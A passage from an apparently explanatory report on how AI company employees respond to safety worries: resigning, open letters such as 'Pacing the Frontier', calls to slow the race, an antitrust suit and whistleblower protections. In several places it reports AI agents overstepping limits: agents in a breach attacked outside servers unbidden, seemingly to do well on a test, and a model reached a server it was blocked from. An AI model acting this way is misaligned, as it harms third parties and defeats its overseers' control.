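She should leave if a like-minded colleague would take over, and stay if the company would appoint someone who lets borderline results through. Only the replacement matters, because her outside work and her public signal are the same in both columns. With these numbers, the better choice changes at r = 50%.

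r is hard to estimate. Hubinger and Marks suggest that worry about AI is common at Anthropic, so a departing researcher's successor may well share her views. But after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, the company broke up their team, and nobody continued the job as they had done it. The comparison also depends on more than skill. Two testers might do equally good work for years but respond differently when a manager asks them to soften a conclusion, and most of the job's value may depend on that response.

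Enough publicity could outweigh even a bad replacement. If resigning were worth 60 in publicity instead of 10, the second column would come to +30. But hardly anyone can count on an audience like Coxon's, and each further resignation is less surprising. A researcher should also count only the effect she couldn't get by speaking while still employed, as Hubinger and Marks did. Contracts that restrict what former staff may say can reduce that effect further.

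Bengio can be read as disputing the value assigned to J. If safety work mostly helps a company ship its next model, a researcher may be overrating how much her job there matters. If J is 40 instead of 100 and her replacement is still compliant, L falls to 28 and leaving is better by 22. Much of the disagreement between Bengio and the people who stay seems to be about J, which neither side has measured.

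The calculation is quite different for capability researchers. Suppose an engineer thinks that faster progress is harmful and that her work speeds it up. Her work at the company has a negative value, say −100, and a slower replacement might do only 80% as much harm. L is then −20, so leaving prevents some harm even before she finds useful work outside the company. The fear of a worse replacement therefore gives her little reason to stay, unless she also restrains her colleagues. The case for following Bengio's advice is stronger for her than for the safety researcher, although safety researchers are probably more likely to follow it.

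That is a problem for advice given to everyone at once, because r falls as more people leave. The first tester to leave may have a like-minded colleague ready to take over, but the tenth may not. If most safety staff left and most capability staff stayed, the company would keep building with fewer people checking its work. If many from both groups left together, the company might be unable to replace them and have to slow down.

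A joint threat to resign could work better than resigning outright or staying regardless, because employees can only threaten to leave while they still work there and are willing to go. In 2023, OpenAI employees stated their demands and lined up other jobs before anyone had to leave. Coxon, Benton and Robinson left one at a time and made their case to the public afterwards, when their employers could no longer keep them by making concessions. Safety staff could use the 2023 method for a different purpose, such as by agreeing to resign together if an executive releases a model that has failed a particular test. They would need capability researchers to join them, because a company in a hurry might soon manage without its testers.

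## Public statements and open letters

An open letter is a public statement, usually short, that many people sign and address to a government, a company or the general public. An employee gives up much less by signing one than by resigning. AI researchers have published several open letters since 2023, and in July 2026 more than a thousand staff of the leading companies signed one about the speed of their own work. A letter can't oblige anyone to do anything, so its effect depends mostly on what signers and readers learn about one another's beliefs.

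### How a joint statement works

Suppose 1,000 employees privately worry that AI is advancing too fast, but each would say so publicly only as part of a group of at least 200. If they all wait for others to speak, nobody does, and each may conclude that few colleagues share the worry. An organiser can solve this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together once there are 200. Nobody has changed their mind about AI, but the worry is now what game theorists call common knowledge, because everyone knows that many colleagues share it and knows that everyone else knows this too.

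Some organisers have aimed for this effect. The organisers of a 2023 statement on extinction risk wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about AI's most severe dangers and that they wanted to create common knowledge, according to AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also used the term "common knowledge" when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026.

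Signing with many others is also safer than speaking alone, because an employer can dismiss one critic far more easily than a thousand, particularly if some of them are managers. Long lists of signatories attract journalists too. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, calls the agreement among staff of such bitter rivals striking. A politician who proposes costly limits on AI can point to the experts who signed instead of defending a technical judgement of her own.

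The wording of an open letter limits how much readers can learn about its signers' views. Every signer has to accept every sentence, so organisers usually have to weaken the letter's demands to get more signatures.

### Statements from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support the letter. No major developer paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

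Anthropic's chief executive still thinks the proposed pause was premature. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying them to learn how to control later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for research, but the signers also wanted time to agree on shared safety rules, which didn't require better models.

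In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no restrictions. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely, and strong public support. CyberScoop listed Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signers, along with Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signers held widely different political views, but no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of that month.

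Executives would sign a statement that called their products potentially catastrophic, but apart from Musk they would not sign one that called for restrictions on their companies. They may have been insincere, or they may have been sincere but afraid that a restriction would bind only the companies that honoured it.

### Pacing the Frontier

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Its signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

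Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the list had 1,134 signatures on the first day. The statement's page later showed 1,171, and by early August Willison saw 1,324. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

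akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list on the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic supplied 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The names include a recruiter and an account executive, so the total isn't a count of researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, relays an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He notes that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

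About 96% of staff at those three companies had therefore not signed. Many of them do unrelated jobs and some may not have heard of the statement in time, so not signing doesn't imply opposition. The signatures also differ in what they show about the signers. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, which takes little courage, and a few may have felt they ought to sign. Signers at Meta and Google had less assurance that their employer approved, since Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google did not immediately respond.

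### A request for tools, reported as a call to slow down

In July, the signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for any company to slow down then. Nolan and Stan both reported this, but other journalists left out the distinction. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opened by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, wrote that they had "begged" for a slowdown.

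Some signers wanted a slowdown, but the headlines attributed that view to all of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment beside his signature that people "must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

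Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, objected that the text was too soft. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, because it let people with very different fears support the same request. The ambiguity also means that the 1,300 signatures can't be cited as evidence that all the signatories fear extinction.

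### Why the signers asked for tools

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that each see a reason to slow down but can't risk doing it alone. Whether a public statement can help them depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival slows. The table gives invented values for one company's outcome.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
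|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2 (shared danger) | 1 |

If racing against a slow rival is worth 4, the company does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Learning that the rival also worries about safety does not change this, and only a penalty or an enforceable agreement would help.

Now suppose racing while the rival slows down is worth only 2, because a disaster would also hurt the company that caused it. The company then does best by doing whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1, so slowing down is better when p is above one half. In this case a public statement can change the company's choice by raising p, and a reliable way of checking on the rival can raise p much further.

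Executives who believe that careless development could kill everyone should see themselves in the second situation. But a rival's promise alone is weak evidence of what the rival will do, so there is reason to want verification tools as well as signatures. The signers didn't specify these tools, which would presumably include ways to measure how much AI is speeding up a company's research and to detect undeclared training runs.

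### The company leaders in September 2026

In early September the leaders began to call for a slowdown. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew worldwide attention the same week.

Amodei published his essay on September 12. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

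Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He stressed that pacing AI development did not mean halting it, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

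The four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose chief scientist had signed the July statement, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

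*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed laws that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The two disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. If an extra year or two is enough, America's lead over China might cover it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than any American lead.

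### The antitrust lawsuit

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money as a result. According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place on September 12, the day of Amodei's essay and the replies to it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

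American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it lets them reach the same decision separately. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the executives made an agreement, and publicly praising a rival's idea falls short of promising to limit one's own product. OpenAI's release of another frontier model in November is also evidence against an agreement. The plaintiffs can, however, quote an exchange that helps their case. Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one.

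Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules. American courts have long protected joint appeals to government, even from competitors who would profit from the result. The July signers, who asked for government action, took much less legal risk than executives who discuss a slowdown among themselves. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make company lawyers wary of letting executives repeat what they said in September.

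The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, presents the case as pro-safety. He warns that AI could "kill us all" if companies control its safety through private agreements. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race is dangerous and, like Rowley, objects to letting the industry police itself.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On October 13, more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems during tests. Companies would report every containment failure to this body, and the reports would eventually become public. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Nichols that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

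Scientists had made a broader request in September 2024, calling for national authorities to respond to AI incidents and, in the long term, an international body (Fortune, 2024). By October 2026, their successors could cite real break-ins. People who find talk of extinction absurd can still want companies to report when their software has attacked someone else's servers.

### What the statements changed

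Several of these statements preceded events that their signers wanted. In most cases something else could also explain the event.

| Statement | Request | What followed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to the largest training runs | No major developer paused | None needed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Britain announced an AI safety summit eight days later | The prime minister had met the company leaders the week before the statement |
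| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban until safe and publicly supported | No government imposed the ban | None needed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for pacing | Leaders endorsed a slower pace in September | Hugging Face breach, faster progress |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | International body for containment failures | Canada was already considering something similar | Canada's AI minister proposed it first |

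The breach makes the effect of the July statement especially hard to assess, because Senator Amy Klobuchar's plans for an AI bill and OpenAI's August pause in training came after both. Amodei linked to the statement in his essay and took the title from it, so the statement provided at least the name for his proposal. But he gave the breach and the speed of progress as his reasons for acting, and he had signed the statement himself.

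The promises to embed evaluators are a clearer case of one statement causing another. Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" when he made the same promise for OpenAI, and nothing else that week explains why he chose that specific promise. The executives probably influenced each other more easily than employees influenced governments because each executive could commit his own company without waiting for a vote.

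Government action is harder to attribute to public statements. In his November essay, Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocated similar steps. He also praised the administration for arranging a hotline with China to report AI incidents. But in mid-September Trump had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and governments have their own reasons to worry about AI agents that break into computers.

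A statement can also change expectations before it changes any policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became more optimistic about the future after *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz observes that such a change comes partly from the statement's likely effects and partly from learning that so many insiders were willing to sign it.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics offer several accounts of why a company would call its own product dangerous. The warning may be advertising, since it makes the product sound powerful, or it may distract the public from present harms. The most popular account is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry's interests. A safety process that costs $50 million a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would ruin a start-up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes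 this charge against Amodei, whose fears, according to its headline, "conveniently crush his competition". When he asked in June for a law allowing the government to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would face the accusation again.

Critics have some good evidence about commercial incentives. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic also did not sign a July letter in which other companies supported open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with its own. It said it had never advocated banning them.

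Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all of these accounts clearly false. He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, as surveys and the careers of Hinton and Bengio suggest. He overstates this when he writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. But Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, so his warnings were probably not meant to advertise it.

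Alexander also argues that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it is hard to believe that he invented the worry to help with a share sale in 2026. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety, and he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories.

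Both arguments support the leaders' sincerity more than they support their proposals. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they sold alcohol when the shops were shut. The Baptists' sincerity did not stop the bootleggers from profiting. An AI executive may be both at once, sincerely preferring safety rules that also suit his company.

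The details of a proposal are therefore a better test than the proposer's history. A company trying to capture regulators would presumably want one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he thinks obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. He also accepted embedded evaluators at Anthropic before any rival had to. These choices count against deliberate capture. However, a limit on the rate of progress could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it begins.

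Alexander's remaining argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and events so far have supported it. OpenAI postponed its plans to go public in 2026 while it worked on safety, and the companies' customers sued them.

### Researchers who reject the warnings

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he disagrees with them about the risks of advanced AI. He has argued for years that making language models bigger won't produce human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a good model of the physical world. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He argues that people compete for status because they evolved as social animals, whereas engineers choose a machine's objectives and can build in limits. He expects AI safety to improve as the machines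 do, just as jet engines could be made safe only once someone had designed one.

LeCun's view of what language models can do now looks wrong, since systems built on them found an unknown software flaw and used it to break into another company. His point about motives doesn't depend on how capable the systems are. OpenAI's agents showed no desire for power when they attacked Hugging Face, and were apparently only trying to do well on a test. This fits his view that the fault lies in how engineers set a system's objectives, which they can change. The disagreement is over whether they will learn to do so before a failure becomes irreversible. LeCun has accused the companies' leaders of seeking regulatory capture, but as Alexander points out, he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so any argument that money discredits their warnings must also apply to his reassurance.

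Other critics think the warnings focus on the wrong problems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the risks of language models, responded to the 2023 pause letter by arguing that talk of imagined future minds was drawing attention away from exploited workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also wanted regulation, but of what companies were already doing.

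The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as gradually. A laboratory may invent a new method in weeks, but companies must build products with it, workers must learn to use them, and laws and habits must adjust. They expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on the access people give it. They argue that audits, monitoring and strict limits on access can therefore keep a very capable system under control before anyone solves alignment.

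In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that would restrict advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because these would concentrate power and leave society relying on a handful of companies not to fail. They prefer resilience, meaning many overlapping defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong.

The Hugging Face breach partly supports each side. The agents did their damage during internal tests, before any customer had adopted the research model, so slow adoption protected nobody. OpenAI had also left its monitoring switched off, failing to apply the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Hugging Face contained the intrusion with its own defences, which is much the kind of resilience they hope for. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably resist an international speed limit on AI research, but they could support most of what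 the 400 scientists asked for in October.

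## What whistleblowers may disclose and how they are protected

A whistleblower reports danger or wrongdoing they learned about through their work. They pass on facts that the employer has kept private, such as a failed safety test, whereas an AI researcher who signs an open letter mostly offers an opinion. Employees usually promise to keep such facts confidential, so they need a law that overrides the promise. The law forbids employers to punish someone for making a report that qualifies as a protected disclosure. American law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

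### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them from ever criticising the company. Vox, a news site, revealed the terms in May 2024. Signers could not tell anyone that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Former staff could usually cash in this equity only through sales that OpenAI arranged, and the company could exclude them from those too.

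Companies often offer extra severance in exchange for silence, and employees who decline keep everything they have earned. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that employees had already earned, which made refusing far more expensive.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He has said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

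OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox story. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had made the same promise to them. Even if OpenAI had never carried out the threat, it gave former employees good reason to keep quiet. They owed their release to press coverage, since the law, as Sayidali and colleagues note, offered them little protection.

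Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. It later promised in its safety policy not to use such terms in a way that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

### What the Right to Warn letter asked

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were no help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

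- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

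The last request is the most controversial, because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed. The signers accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. But the signers were asking for promises, which companies can withdraw, as Google did with its pledge on weapons, so lasting protection would have to come from legislation.

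### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

Few people have blown the whistle on AI companies, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in other industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. They filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews and news reports, and gave a range where the sources left a fact unclear. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is 57–67%.

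The typical whistleblower was a well-educated, middle-aged employee of a large organisation. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also bore a grudge. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Four people received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

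Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous tips, give advice and pay rewards. Their model is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Only 27% of the sample had a financial motive, but just four people had used a legal process that could have paid them. Because such rewards are a share of the fine, California's cap of $1 million per violation would limit even a 30% reward to $300,000 per violation, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked.

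These figures are a rough guide at best. The sample leaves out people whose reports had no effect and people who never spoke up. It also favours famous cases, in which anonymity is probably rarer. Even if the sample were random, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. Beri and Baker reply that studies without the bias towards famous cases found some of the same patterns, including moral motives and the gradual move to outside channels.

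The difference in industry may matter more than the sample size. At least 90% of these whistleblowers knew the general scope of the wrongdoing, most commonly fraud or a breach of safety rules. An AI researcher, by contrast, may have to report a danger she can only estimate, at a company that may have done nothing illegal.

### From noticing a danger to seeking a remedy

Before someone can disclose a danger, she has to notice and recognise it. AI staff often see only part of the evidence. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised network traffic without grasping its significance. Someone who is unsure what she has seen may sensibly wait for more evidence, but that evidence may go to another team. Beri and Baker's advice service would help because a potential whistleblower could ask whether her suspicion was strong enough to justify a report.

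She then needs evidence, and collecting it is risky. Copying files to a personal device can breach her contract and expose her to a claim that she stole trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It offers little protection to someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law. It also covers disclosing a secret, which is different from taking home large numbers of documents. It is usually safer to note what happened, when, and where the company keeps the records, and to ask a lawyer before copying anything.

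Most employers prefer that staff report concerns internally. OpenAI and Anthropic let staff report suspected breaches of their safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on serious risks. The company must send the whistleblower monthly updates. Every quarter, it must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

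People may still hold back because they doubt that anyone will act, which deterred at least 40% of Beri and Baker's sample, or because they fear losing their colleagues' respect, which deterred at least 47%. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If four people ran a test, their manager can probably guess which of them reported the result.

A researcher can also report to a public authority, but it isn't obvious which one. SB 53 protects certain reports to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A researcher may therefore risk her career to inform an office that can do little more than pass the report on.

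Going to the press is faster and was effective against OpenAI's exit agreements, but American law protects private-sector employees much less when they talk to journalists. SB 53 doesn't include journalists among the people staff may report to. The First Amendment doesn't protect employees from retaliation by a private employer, because it restrains only the government.

Retaliation is often hard to prove, because the employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had got into trouble partly for sending the board a memo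 about weak security. The company said his concerns had not led to his departure and accused him of leaking, which he disputed. Outsiders don't have the evidence to settle either case. Dismissal is a greater threat to foreign staff, because a worker on an H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under SB 53, she has to show only that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. The order stays in force during an appeal.

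These rules would help someone in a disputed dismissal only if that person qualifies for protection. The safety executive probably would not have qualified, because child safety is outside the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. An arbitration clause can create another obstacle by sending the dispute to a private hearing.

### How the laws differ

California's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reported a violation of law to the government or to a manager. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, added protection for some reports of legal but dangerous activity. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those with over $500 million in annual revenue must provide an internal reporting channel.

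The danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which excludes cyberattacks that a person directs.

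Only a "covered employee" may report a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law. SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and certain thefts of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide.

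Section 740 of New York's labour law is broader. Since 2022 it has protected current and former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A serious danger to one person can be enough. The employee must normally try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger.

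The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects the widest range of people, including contractors, trainees, shareholders, and whistleblowers' colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects people who go to the press if a report to the authorities has brought no adequate response in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields. The EU's AI Act added breaches of that Act to the directive's coverage from August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

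A U.S. federal law is still only a proposal. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of, among other things, "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. BillTrack50 lists remedies that include getting the job back, double back pay and damages, and notes that employees could not give up these rights in a contract or an arbitration agreement.

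| Law | Who it covers | Which dangers | Who may receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
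| EU directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, trainees, shareholders, connected relatives and colleagues | Breaches of listed EU laws | Internal channels, authorities, and the press under conditions | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| Proposed federal act | Current and former AI employees | Breaches of law and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Congress, federal authorities, the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

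Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with six co-sponsors from both parties. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee and has not advanced since. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment is better than the original bill because it also covers contractors.

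Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House of Representatives had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated December 8. It was still a bill at that point, so the whistleblower amendment did not yet protect anyone, even if it had survived the negotiations over the final text.

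### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier AI company runs the network where her colleagues test unreleased models. In May 2026 she sees that a model has reached an internal server it should have been blocked from. The model has not injured anyone or damaged anything, and the company has not broken any law. She tells her manager, who has the server rebuilt and considers the matter closed. She expects the model to try again somewhere more dangerous and wants to warn the government.

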